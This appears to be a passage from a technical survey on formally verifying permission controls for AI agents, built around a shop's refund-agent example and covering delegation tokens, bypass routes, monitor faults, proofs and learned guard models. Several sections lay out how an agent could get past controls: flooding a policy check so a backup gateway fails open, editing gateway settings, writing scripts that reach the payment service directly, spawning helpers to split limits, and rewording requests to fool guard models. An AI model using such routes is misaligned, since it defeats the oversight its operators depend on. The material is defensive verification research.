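When one agent delegates work to another, it may also pass on some of its permissions. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes a central service that issues a signed token for each delegation, listing what the receiving agent may do. If $\sigma_i$ is the set of permissions at step $i$ of the chain, the service requires

$$\sigma_{i+1} \subseteq \sigma_i$$

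If the shop's agent is allowed to read orders and issue refunds, it can let a helper read orders but can't give the helper access to payroll.

This is one of seven properties. Five others require that the original policies stay in force, that every action be traceable, that damage after a violation be limited, and that an agent make only permitted calls and return only permitted types of output. Patil checked these six properties with TLC, which found no violation in 2,744,789 states.

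The seventh property requires each sub-task to serve the user's original goal. A small language model checks this intent by comparing descriptions of the two, so the property holds only with some probability. Before special training, the model caught 1.7% of malicious sub-tasks. Training on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%, but the intent check caught only 13% of carefully reworded attacks. The limits on calls and outputs blocked all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark without the intent check. However, Patil designed both the benchmark and the defences, and these limits can't stop an agent from misusing a call it is allowed to make.

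Patil also asks what happens if an attacker gets around several properties at once. This looks like a check of multiple failures. With seven properties, there are

$$2^7 - 2 = 126$$

combinations in which at least one property fails and at least one still holds. Patil concludes that the attacker's power is limited in all 126.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Each of the 126 combinations of failed properties leaves at least one property in place by definition, so counting them doesn't show that the remaining properties prevent serious harm. The calculation also treats an attacker's options when several properties fail as the overlap between what the attacker could do by evading each one separately. That overlap can only shrink as more properties fail, whereas the attacker's real options should stay the same or grow. Finally, the central service enforces all seven properties, so an attacker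 who takes it over defeats them all at once. Patil acknowledges this, but none of the 126 combinations covers this case.

Failures of the service itself were tested only in a separate simulation, with three copies of the service and a rule that two must sign each token. The service kept issuing tokens with one copy down and refused with two down. The simulation covered nine scenarios, including one in which a copy produced false signatures. Patil suggests that agents that can't reach the service could use cached permissions for a limited time. A recently withdrawn permission might then still work, and neither the simulation nor the TLA+ check is reported to cover this.

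### How much enforcement anyone has proved

These projects go further than most permission systems for agents. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set limits on an agent. Eleven use formal methods to define their policies, such as temporal logic or labels that track private data. Twelve enforce their policies without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none has a proof that its enforcement is correct. Two systems, f-secure and FORGE, include a formal analysis of their architecture, but the analysis doesn't show that their code follows that architecture.

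An exactly defined policy can still be enforced incorrectly. A shop can specify that refunds must not exceed $500 and still have a bug in the program that reads the amount. Even when the program that applies the policy has been proved correct, it can receive wrong values. Yu and colleagues, comparing their own system NOMOS with earlier work, point out that VeriGuard verifies its policy code but uses a language model to supply the values that the code checks. ActGov's use of a language model creates the same problem.

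Michael and Roesner's search ended in early June 2026. LeanGuard and Agenra have since narrowed the gap by proving properties of the code that decides on each call, but neither proves that every call reaches that code.

The review also examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most either asked the user for approval often or relied on an AI reviewer that gave the user little control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. They couldn't inspect the agents' internal policies because all five products are closed-source. Outsiders therefore can't verify these products the way researchers verified PocketFlow.

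### Permissions, routes and failures in one check

Checking permissions and required intermediaries separately can miss an error that appears only after a failure. Suppose the shop gives its backup gateway its own copy of the policy check, with an old limit of $1,000. Every route now passes through a policy check, so a search for routes that bypass it finds none. The main copy limits refunds to $500, so a solver that examines the main copy's rules finds no error either. But if the main gateway goes down, the shop can pay a $700 refund through the backup.

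A combined check would search for a set of failed components $F$, a route $\pi$ and a refund $x$ such that

$$|F| \le k\ \wedge\ \text{open}_F(\pi)\ \wedge\ P_{F,\pi}(x)\ \wedge\ \big(\text{amount}(x) > 500\ \vee\ \text{check} \notin \pi\big)$$

The first two conditions require that at most $k$ components are down and that the route to the payment service is open with those components down. The third requires the rules in effect on that route to allow the refund. The last requires the refund to violate constraint A or constraint B. In the example, the search finds such a refund with $k = 1$. If a search finds none, both constraints hold when at most $k$ components are down, although this formula doesn't cover timing errors such as a double payment.

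A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no system that performs this check for an AI agent. The table shows which parts of it the main projects cover.

| Project | Permissions | Required intermediaries | Component failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues, Agentproof | Rules about which tools may run and in what order | Searches for paths that avoid a human step | None |
| Allegrini and colleagues, catalogue | Only validated agents and tools | States the requirement but assumes validation works | Failed sub-tasks, retries and fallbacks |
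| Sankar and colleagues, LeanGuard | Detailed rules for each call | Assumes every call reaches the monitor | Missing facts and unknown outcomes |
| Moon and Varshney, PocketFlow proof | Approved tools and folders | Assumes there is no other route | None |
| Patil, SentinelAgent | Permissions that can only narrow | Assumes every call reaches the central service | Nine scenarios, simulated separately |

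Other work on agents covers different pairs of the three topics of permissions, required intermediaries and component failures. *Soteria* (2026) defines a run as correct if its sequence of calls meets every specification and each call meets its tool's precondition. Such specifications could express both permissions and required steps, but the definition does not separately record which components are down. Zhu and Wang's model of a shared budget includes crashes and restarts, but it assumes that agents can pay only through the gateway.

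VMN comes closer to the combined check because it covers routes, middlebox rules and failures together, but it applies to computer networks. To do the same for the refund agent, an engineer would need a description of each gateway's routes, rules and behaviour when the policy check is down.

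## Does the running system match the one that was verified?

Suppose an engineer describes the refund agent's routes, rules and failure settings, and a solver proves from this description that constraints A and B hold in every failure scenario. The result applies to the shop only if the description is accurate. Let $D_F$ be the described deployment with the components in $F$ down, and $S_F$ the shop's real system with the same components down. The proof carries over if

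$$\forall F \in \mathcal{F}:\quad \text{Runs}(S_F) \subseteq \text{Runs}(D_F)$$

The description must allow everything the real system can do. Extra behavior in the description can only cause false alarms, but omitting a real run is dangerous because the solver never checks that run.

### Where the two can differ

| Difference | Example in the shop | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing connection | The agent's software has its own payment tool, which isn't on the engineer's map | Refunds skip both gateways |
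| Credential that works elsewhere | A key on the agent's machine also works directly at the payment service | Refunds skip both gateways |
| Changed configuration | During an outage, an operator sets the main gateway to fail open and forgets to change it back | Refunds go out unchecked whenever the policy check is down |
| Wrong assumption about failures | The manual says that the gateway refuses calls after a timeout, but this version lets them through | A slow policy check has the same effect as none |
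| Bug in the enforcing code | The policy check reads "1,000" as 1 | A $1,000 refund passes as a $1 refund |

The first two differences break complete mediation. The shop could easily overlook them because a gateway still correctly handles every refund that reaches it, and its log has no entry for refunds that bypass it.

### Measuring which actions a control checks

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how much of an agent's activity a control can check from different positions. They list 15 kinds of path an action can take from the model's decision to its effect, and describe eight designs, ranging from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, programs and network connections.

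For each path and design, they worked out which of three outcomes the action should have. The control *checks* the action if the action passes through it. Something outside the policy, such as a network block, may *prevent* the action. Otherwise, the action *bypasses* the control.

| Position of the control | Kinds of path it checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Plain gateway for remote tool calls | 1 |
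| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 |
| Kernel, in principle | 13 |

These counts exclude paths whose outcome depends on how an operator connects the parts. Putting a gateway in front of a control in the agent's software lets the operator inspect some actions in more detail, but the count stays at five. Toyoda and colleagues classified more products as gateways than as any other type.

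A control in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. It can detect that a program has contacted the payment service, but not that the program asked for a $700 refund. It could therefore help with constraint B by closing off other routes, but constraint A needs a component that can read the amount.

The researchers then tested the designs by replaying 15 fixed actions without a language model, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers checked the control's own log against that record. Each run began only after the control had refused a forbidden test action and logged the refusal, because a program that has started may not be enforcing anything yet.

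The results matched the predictions for the actions tested. A gateway and a control in the agent's software together checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, the kernel tool, checked seven of those other eight and no tool calls. It fell short of the kernel's theoretical coverage because a kernel tool detects only the events its developers have connected it to. Based on the separate results, all three controls together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but nobody ran that combination.

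The 15 test actions cover only 4 of the 15 kinds of path, so most of the figures in the table come from analysis of the designs. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and nothing proves that it is complete. A control may also make the wrong decision about an action it checks. Whatever the exact counts, a control can check only the actions that pass through it, so a buyer needs to know which ones do.

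### Building the description from the live system

A program can draw the map from the system's real settings, whereas an engineer working from memory or a design document will describe the system that the shop meant to build. Network verifiers do this with routers' configuration files, and Agentproof does it with workflow graphs. For the refund agent, the program would collect the failure settings of both gateways, the rules in every copy of the policy check, the network's restrictions and a list of which machine holds which key.

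No tool seems to do all of this for agents yet. The closest is a step in guardscope that reads a control's source code and predicts which of the 15 kinds of path the control can check, citing the files that support each prediction.

Extraction also introduces errors. At Alibaba, wrong or outdated network data caused most mismatches between Hoyan's predictions and the live routers. An extraction program also can't report a key that nobody recorded, or that a gateway version doesn't apply its failure setting.

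### Giving the intermediary the only key

The shop can avoid some of these errors by making unknown routes useless. *aiAuthZ* recommends three measures, from weakest to strongest:

- A program scans the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's.
- The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway.
- The gateway keeps all the secrets. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway fills in the real key after it has authorised the call.

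With the third measure, a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key, so the engineer no longer needs a perfect list of the agent's tools.

If both of the shop's gateways hold the payment key, every refund has to cross a gateway, but the backup can still skip the policy check. To enforce constraint B, the shop could have the policy check sign each refund it approves and have the payment service reject refunds without a valid signature. The signature has to cover the order and the amount, or someone could attach it to a different refund. Constraint B would then hold even if an operator set the backup gateway to fail open, because an unchecked refund would have no signature. However, no refunds could go out while the policy check is down.

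Wang (2026) built something similar in *ZeroGate*. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. Before the action goes out, a gate compares the pass with the final request and marks the pass as used. But in Wang's research version, the service that carries out the action accepts a receipt from the caller without confirming that the gate recorded it. Wang acknowledges that this falls short of complete mediation if the caller is hostile. The shop's payment service would have to verify the signature itself.

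### Checking again after every change

An accurate description of a system can become wrong when the system changes. The scanning program from *aiAuthZ* reads the configuration files of common agent runtimes, the programs that run agents. It reports an error if a runtime has both the gateway and built-in tools that do the same work. In a test, it passed a locked-down setup and failed one with overlapping tools.

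The problem this check addresses occurred in trials with two runtimes whose built-in tools were still on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. The scanner reports failure in machine-readable form, so a team can run it automatically and reject any change that fails. But it covers only certain runtimes, so a pass doesn't rule out a hand-built connection.

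The shop should also rerun its solver when a setting, a credential or the placement of a component changes. For example, moving the policy check onto the main gateway's machine changes no rule, but one machine failure could then disable both. An operating system update can matter too. Toyoda and colleagues had to keep to one kernel version for their ActPlane test because the tool wouldn't load on two others they tried.

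Wang points out that when the fingerprint of the current settings matches that of an approved copy, this shows only that the two agree, and both may be out of date. If the shop lowers its refund limit but nobody updates either the live rules or the approved copy, the fingerprints still match.

### Stopping a safeguard on purpose

The most direct way to test an assumption about a failure is to cause the failure. Before operators start enforcing a gate's decisions, Wang advises them to call the protected service directly with the agent's actual credentials. Wang also advises them to stop the gate and confirm that no other program can carry out the protected action.

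Wang recommends these tests but did not run them on a live deployment. The experiments covered ten controlled cases. In one, eight programs tried to use the same pass at once, and the gate admitted only one. In another, Wang killed the program after the gate had recorded an approval but before the request went out. The gate refused to accept the pass again, and the test software recovered the request from its saved copy. Each case ran only once, so the results show that the right outcome is possible but not how reliably it occurs.

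The shop may not want to stage all 32 failure scenarios with real money, but it can start with the one from the solver's earlier counterexample, in which the main gateway and the policy check were both down and the backup failed open. Suppose the shop changes the backup to fail closed and the solver then finds no violation. An employee can stop the main gateway and the policy check, request a $1 refund to the shop's own account, and see whether the money moves. If it does, some part of the description is wrong.

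If the money doesn't move, the payment service might have been down. To rule that out, the employee has to send the same refund with everything running, before and after the outage, and confirm that it goes through. A second test should slow the policy check instead of stopping it, because a gateway may handle a late answer differently from a refused connection.

Such tests work well alongside a proof. The proof covers every scenario in the description, and the test shows whether the description predicts what the real system does.

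### Monitors that don't receive their evidence

Testing a system by stopping a safeguard won't reveal a safeguard that is running but no longer receives the information it needs. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) studied repairs to public software for AI applications and agents, and confirmed 18 cases of this kind in 11 groups of projects. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault reached a point where the software should have enforced a rule, for example by blocking an output or pausing a tool call.

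NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, had one of these faults. Its detector correctly flagged a forbidden pattern, but the surrounding software never connected that result to the decision to block, so the output went through.

Liao groups the cases by the first link that was broken:

| Broken link | What the refund agent's version might look like | Cases |
|---|---|---|
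| The evidence is in a different place | The amount moves to a new field, and the policy check reads the old one | 5 |
| The result doesn't reach the decision | The check answers "refuse" in a form that the gateway doesn't recognise | 5 |
| The monitor trusts the wrong source | The check reads the model's description of the refund instead of the actual call | 4 |
| The monitor doesn't cover a new kind of message | The software adds group refunds, and the check examines only single ones | 4 |

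To confirm a fault, Liao placed a harmless marker in the affected spot and ran both the faulty and repaired versions. The test recorded whether the monitor saw the marker and, where the monitor could enforce something, whether it acted. These are separate questions, as the NeMo Guardrails case shows. In five cases Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault.

In eight of the 18 cases, the software had begun to support a new form of request or message that an existing safety rule didn't yet cover. An update can therefore add something that a monitor doesn't cover without causing any visible error. But Liao compared each faulty version only with its repair, not with an earlier working version, so the study doesn't show that an update broke a monitor that used to work. It also doesn't show how common the problem is. Liao found no such fault in a random batch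 of 55 code changes, and a later review of 300 recent proposed changes had confirmed one more.

The shop can use the same method after each update. It sends a $501 test refund in every format the new version supports, then confirms that the policy check recorded the amount and that the gateway refused the refund.

### Proving the enforcing code

A proof can directly address only the last difference in the first table, a bug in the enforcing code. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating system core that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory). Its developers proved that its code always behaves as its specification describes, which is the inclusion $\text{Runs}(S) \subseteq \text{Runs}(D)$ for a single program. The seL4 project notes that the proof also rules out classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

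seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the result depends on:

- About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the only channels are those in the model, which leaves out timing.

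On some processors, an automatic tool also checks the compiled program against the source code, so the proof there doesn't rely on the compiler. The developers argue that a list of what the proof relies on is useful in itself, because someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. A team that verifies its deployment could publish a similar list, with entries such as "only the policy check holds the signing key".

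*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few companies would put that much work into verifying a gateway they update every month.

### What 123 verified libraries show

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, and a program can check them. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

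The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test enters a library at a particular point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such entry points and show that the test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input under 64 MB.

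Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of seL4's proof.

However, the library proofs show only that the code doesn't crash, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. A library can return a wrong answer without crashing, so the comparison with 20 person-years overstates how much the effort needed to prove full correctness has fallen.

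A proof that no input can crash the policy check would still be valuable for the refund agent. The agent chooses what it sends to the check, so if some odd input could crash the check, the agent could cause the failure that opens a bypass path. Even with this proof, power cuts, overload and expired certificates can take the check down, so the failure scenario stays on the shop's list.

The library proofs also use a model of RISC-V processors, but many servers run on x86, where the same source code compiles to different instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announces a machine-checked proof covering the whole execution of one x86 program on Linux. Zellic, a security company, also used AI models with expert guidance. Leip argues that proving properties of the compiled program greatly reduces the trusted base, since nobody has to assume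 that the compiler is free of bugs.

### What cheaper proofs leave open

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker, itself a small, verified program, catches an AI system's mistakes in a proof. If proofs become easy enough to produce, the supplier of a gateway could create a new one for every release instead of relying on a proof of an older version.

The proof could still be about the wrong rule, though. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. In one example they give, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal descriptions of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and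 Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

Suppose the shop's supplier proves that the policy check refuses every call whose `amount` field is above 500. An update then moves the amount to a field called `total`. The check finds nothing in `amount`, so it approves a $700 refund. The proof is still valid, but the specification was too weak. It should have required the check to approve a refund only if it has read an amount of at most $500. A check that met that specification would block all refunds after the update, and someone would soon notice.

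The trusted base also includes decisions people make about the system, such as where to store the payment key, which machine runs the policy check and whether to leave the main gateway failing open after an outage. No proof about the gateway's code covers these decisions.

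## What changes when the agent or its guard is a learned component?

A learned component gets its behaviour from training, so it has no written rules that an engineer could read or translate for a solver. This causes little trouble when the agent's own model is the only learned component, but much more when a safeguard is learned too.

### When only the agent is learned

As in the earlier checks, the verifier lets the agent's model output anything. Let $M$ be any program that reads what has happened so far and produces tool calls, and let $D_F$ now stand for the rest of the deployment in failure scenario $F$. The goal becomes

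$$\forall M,\ \forall F \in \mathcal{F}:\quad (M \parallel D_F) \models \varphi$$

where $M \parallel D_F$ means that $M$ runs as the agent inside $D_F$.

Suppose the shop has set both gateways to consult the policy check and fail closed. If the payment service pays a refund, one of the gateways forwarded it, so the check approved it. The check approves only amounts up to $500, so constraint A holds. This argument does not depend on $M$, so the shop can switch models or retrain the current one without a new proof, and the result still holds if a customer's message hijacks the agent. A new tool or credential requires a new proof because it changes $D_F$.

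*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger form of the same assumption. It treats the agent as an adversary that knows every rule and every available action, splits forbidden goals into harmless-looking steps and tries to change the rules. It also assumes that the agent can't get around the monitor or alter the solver.

With this approach, the verifier can report violations that may never happen in practice. Suppose the shop wants the agent to read an order before refunding it, and the model has always done so, but no other component enforces this step. The verifier still reports a violation. The shop then has to make the gateway enforce the step or do without a proof.

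The rules also can't rely on the model's judgement, so they block some actions that a sensible employee would allow, such as a justified $650 refund.

The proof also doesn't show that permitted actions are wise. The agent could request a $500 refund for each of 1,000 customers who returned nothing. If the employees who review the approval queue accept these requests, the shop loses $500,000 even though constraints A and B both hold. A cap on the daily total would limit the loss, but it would apply equally to deserved and undeserved refunds.

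### When a safeguard is learned too

To catch undeserved refunds, the shop might add a guard model that reads the conversation and judges whether the claim is fraudulent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that frontier developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations. It warns that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight, and lists methods for verifying it as a research priority.

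The deletion test works for a guard model as it does for any other intermediary, because the routes don't depend on how the guard decides. It can prove that the guard approves every refund before the shop pays it:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{paid}(r) \rightarrow \text{approved}(r))$$

But the shop wants to know that it pays no fraudulent refund, which takes a further assumption:

$$\forall r:\ \text{approved}(r) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{fraud}(r)$$

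Without a proof of the second line, the result is conditional, much as VMN's proofs depend on a firewall classifying traffic correctly.

The shop can still find out which constraints need this assumption. The verifier treats the guard like the agent, as a component that may give any answer, and checks what survives. Let $R(x)$ mean that the written rules allow refund $x$, and $g(x)$ that the guard approves it. If a refund needs both, then

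$$(R(x) \wedge g(x)) \rightarrow R(x)$$

This is true whatever the guard answers, so no mistake by the guard can break constraint A. But if the shop lets the guard grant exceptions for loyal customers, a refund needs only $R(x) \vee g(x)$, and one wrong approval can release $5,000. A guard model should therefore only be able to refuse requests that the rules would otherwise allow.

### Where the assumption enters a proof

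Wu and colleagues' design has the agent submit each action as structured data with fixed fields. A program translates this request $j$ into a formula, and a solver checks it together with the current state $s$ and the safety rules $\Phi$:

$$C = s \wedge [\![j]\!] \wedge \Phi$$

If $C$ contains a contradiction, the system blocks the action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

Wu and colleagues prove by induction that the system never reaches an unsafe state. The starting state is safe. When the solver finds a contradiction, the system doesn't act, so the state remains safe. When it finds none, they have to show that the state after the action is also safe. For this step they assume "structured intent fidelity", which means that the real action does what the formula describes and has no other effects.

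Despite its name, the assumption doesn't require the agent to be honest. If the solver and the payment service receive the same order number and amount, the assumption concerns only ordinary software, which engineers can test or verify. But if a language model has to work out which card a customer means by "the one I used last time", the assumption also covers that model's judgement. Wu and colleagues recognise that using another model to interpret requests would bring back the uncertainty they want to remove.

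Their main example resembles the refund agent. An agent with privilege level $p = 1$ may transfer up to a daily limit $\ell = 500$, and $o$ is the amount it has sent so far. Two rules must always hold:

$$o \le \ell \qquad\qquad (\ell \ne 500) \rightarrow (p \ge 10)$$

If the agent splits a $600 transfer into two of $300, the second would bring $o$ to 600, so the solver blocks it. If the agent tries to raise the limit, the second rule blocks the attempt because the agent's privilege level is too low.

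The example also shows how easily such rules can leave gaps. The solver checks whether a safe next state is *possible*, so it can choose any value that the description leaves open. The paper's description of a change to the limit doesn't require the privilege level to stay the same. Unless the software adds this condition, the solver could choose a level of 10 and allow the change. The description also doesn't exclude negative transfers, which would reduce the recorded spending and make room for more. An engineer can close these gaps by adding $p' = p$ and requiring every amount to be positive. Using the solver to search for an *unsafe* next state would also have exposed the missing condition on $p$.

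In tests of this example with five agent models, the solver decided every case correctly and took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A language model acting as judge was between 43.3% and 100% accurate, depending on the agent model. Wu and colleagues designed both the rules and the attacks, and describe the tests as illustrations. They also acknowledge that their method shows only that actions comply with the written rules, which doesn't guarantee that the actions are safe.

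### Why a guard's mistakes don't fit a failure budget

A crashed policy check is down for every refund, so the verifier can describe the failure with one variable. A guard model can judge some requests correctly and others wrongly without anything breaking. Because its mistakes depend on the request, the verifier needs a condition $w(x)$ that is true if the guard wrongly approves request $x$.

The gateway's failure setting doesn't help when a learned guard gives a wrong answer, because the answer still arrives on time. The same is true of stale rules, but an engineer can at least compare those with the current rules.

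Attackers make this worse because they can choose the request. A power cut rarely happens just as someone submits a false claim, but a fraudster can reword the claim until the guard accepts it. One weakness is enough:

$$\exists x:\ w(x)$$

The trained intent check in SentinelAgent, for example, missed most of the carefully reworded attacks.

Suppose the shop adds a second guard and requires both to approve each refund. With a failure budget of one, the verifier would ignore the case in which both are wrong, since that counts as two failures. But one well-chosen message could fool both:

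$$\exists x:\ w_1(x) \wedge w_2(x)$$

If the guards are copies of the same model, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are likely to be nearly identical, so the second guard adds little protection. Two different models may still share weaknesses because they learned from similar data. An engineer can list which programs share a machine or a power supply, but nobody has a comparable list of the weaknesses that two models share.

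The cautious choice is to keep guard mistakes out of the budget and assume that the guard may be wrong in every scenario, even when nothing has failed. Constraints A and B can still hold under this assumption, but a constraint against paying fraudulent claims can't. Any assurance about fraud has to come from measuring how often the guard is wrong.

### Agents that change their own deployment

A proof about $D_F$ assumes that the deployment stays as the engineer described it. The refund agent has only a few tools, but an agent that can run commands or write files may be able to change the deployment while working.

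| What the agent does | Example in the shop | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code | A new script sends refunds straight to the payment service | Programs that the agent starts have no payment key and can reach the payment service only through a gateway |
| Edits configuration | The agent sets the backup gateway to fail open | Only an operator's account can change gateways, rules or network settings |
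| Starts further agents | Ten helpers each spend up to a limit meant for one agent | A helper gets no permission that its parent lacks, and all of them share one spending limit |
| Overloads a safeguard | Thousands of harmless calls keep the policy check too busy to answer | The gateways limit how many calls the agent can send to the check |

To verify these constraints, the engineer must treat the settings as part of the system's state and the agent's edits as possible steps. A model checker can then find a sequence in which the agent changes the backup's setting on Monday and a crash opens the bypass path on Thursday. The rule that protects the spending limit in Wu and colleagues' example is a small constraint of this type.

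Some agents, such as a coding agent that maintains the shop's gateways, have to edit configuration as part of their job. The shop can allow these edits but require each one to pass through a program that verifies the proposed deployment and applies the edit only if the constraints still hold. This is constraint B with configuration changes in place of refunds. The agent must have no way to edit the verifying program or the constraints it checks.

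Overload also affects the failure budget. A budget of one makes sense for accidents, since two unrelated crashes at the same time may be rare. But a failure that the agent can cause at will isn't rare, so it shouldn't use up any of the budget. If $A$ is the set of components that the agent can take down, the verifier should check every scenario with

$$|F \setminus A| \le k$$

In the version of the refund agent whose backup consults the check but fails open, constraint B held under any one failure. Constraint B no longer holds if the agent can overload the check. The main gateway stops, which uses up the budget of one failure, and the agent then floods the check until the backup lets a refund through.

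### How far neural-network verification reaches

One could try to prove that a guard model judges correctly instead of assuming it. Researchers have proved properties of trained networks for years, and an annual competition compares their tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The leading tools start from a range of values for each input and calculate a range for each later part of the network, up to the output. If even the worst output in the calculated range is acceptable, the property holds for every input in the starting range. The calculated ranges are often too wide to settle the question, so the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

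Most of the properties concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For an image $x_0$ and a largest permitted change $\epsilon$ in any pixel value, the property is

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \ \rightarrow\ \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0)$$

The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on four of the benchmarks.

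| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | Proved all 18 cases |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | Proved 123 of 200 |
| Two sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence's rewordings get the right label | Proved 418 and refuted 662 of 1,080 |
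| 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules over whole ranges of aircraft states | Proved 139 and refuted 47 of 186 |

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The tiny transformers were harder for the tool to verify than a network about 2,000 times their size, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. This matters because guard models are usually transformers, and even Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the transformers in the table.

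Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This result needs some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so a false report of a proof would probably go undetected. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Verification tools for neural networks contain bugs, like other software. In a competition between such tools, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none on the main track, although its two developers had built it in two months with Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a result has to include the tool in the trusted base.

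The sentence classifiers are the closest of these networks to a guard model. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checked whether the small classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. In 61% of cases, the classifier gave a wrong label somewhere in the box. Even a successful proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

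*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that formal verification methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that they will become feasible for checking individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

### Why "harmful" has no formal definition

Even a faster verifier would need a precisely defined property to check. Every refund request either meets the condition "the amount is at most 500" or doesn't, but no known formula separates harmful requests from harmless ones this exactly.

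Local robustness makes sense for images because a tiny change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no similar measure of distance, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and two sentences with no words in common can express the same request.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, therefore define harm by example. A guard model turns each text into a list of numbers, and its final layer combines these numbers into a score. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through three guard models that they had trained themselves, and drew boxes around the resulting points. They then calculated the lowest score that any point in a box could get. If feature $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the lowest score before the final scaling is

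$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. For example, suppose $b$ is zero and there are two features. One ranges from 1 to 3 with weight 2, and the other from 0 to 4 with weight −1. The lowest score is $2 \cdot 1 - 4 = -2$, which scales to a toxicity of about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would miss that point, so the box has a hole.

The researchers found a hole in every box they tested, for guard models based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The method can't turn a point back into text, so some holes may be points that no text produces. The result therefore doesn't show that all three models miss real toxic texts in the same way. Some boxes also enclosed many harmless texts, which a guard should let through.

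Even a box without holes wouldn't have proved much, because the single box for the Llama model contained only 23% of the new toxic texts in a test. Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version, which gave coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the normal threshold. Those figures depend on how well a fitted distribution represents toxic text in general.

Fraud is just as hard to define from a conversation, but the shop can sometimes use a record instead of a judgement. For example, a rule can require a database entry showing that the warehouse scanned the parcel, so no guard model has to judge whether the customer returned the product. A solver can check this rule, but the scan doesn't prove that the product was in the parcel, since a dishonest customer could send back an empty box.

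### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees that extend well beyond databases. This requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to produce a proof that the system meets the specification under that model. For the refund agent, the description $D$ would have to include customers and parcels as well as gateways.

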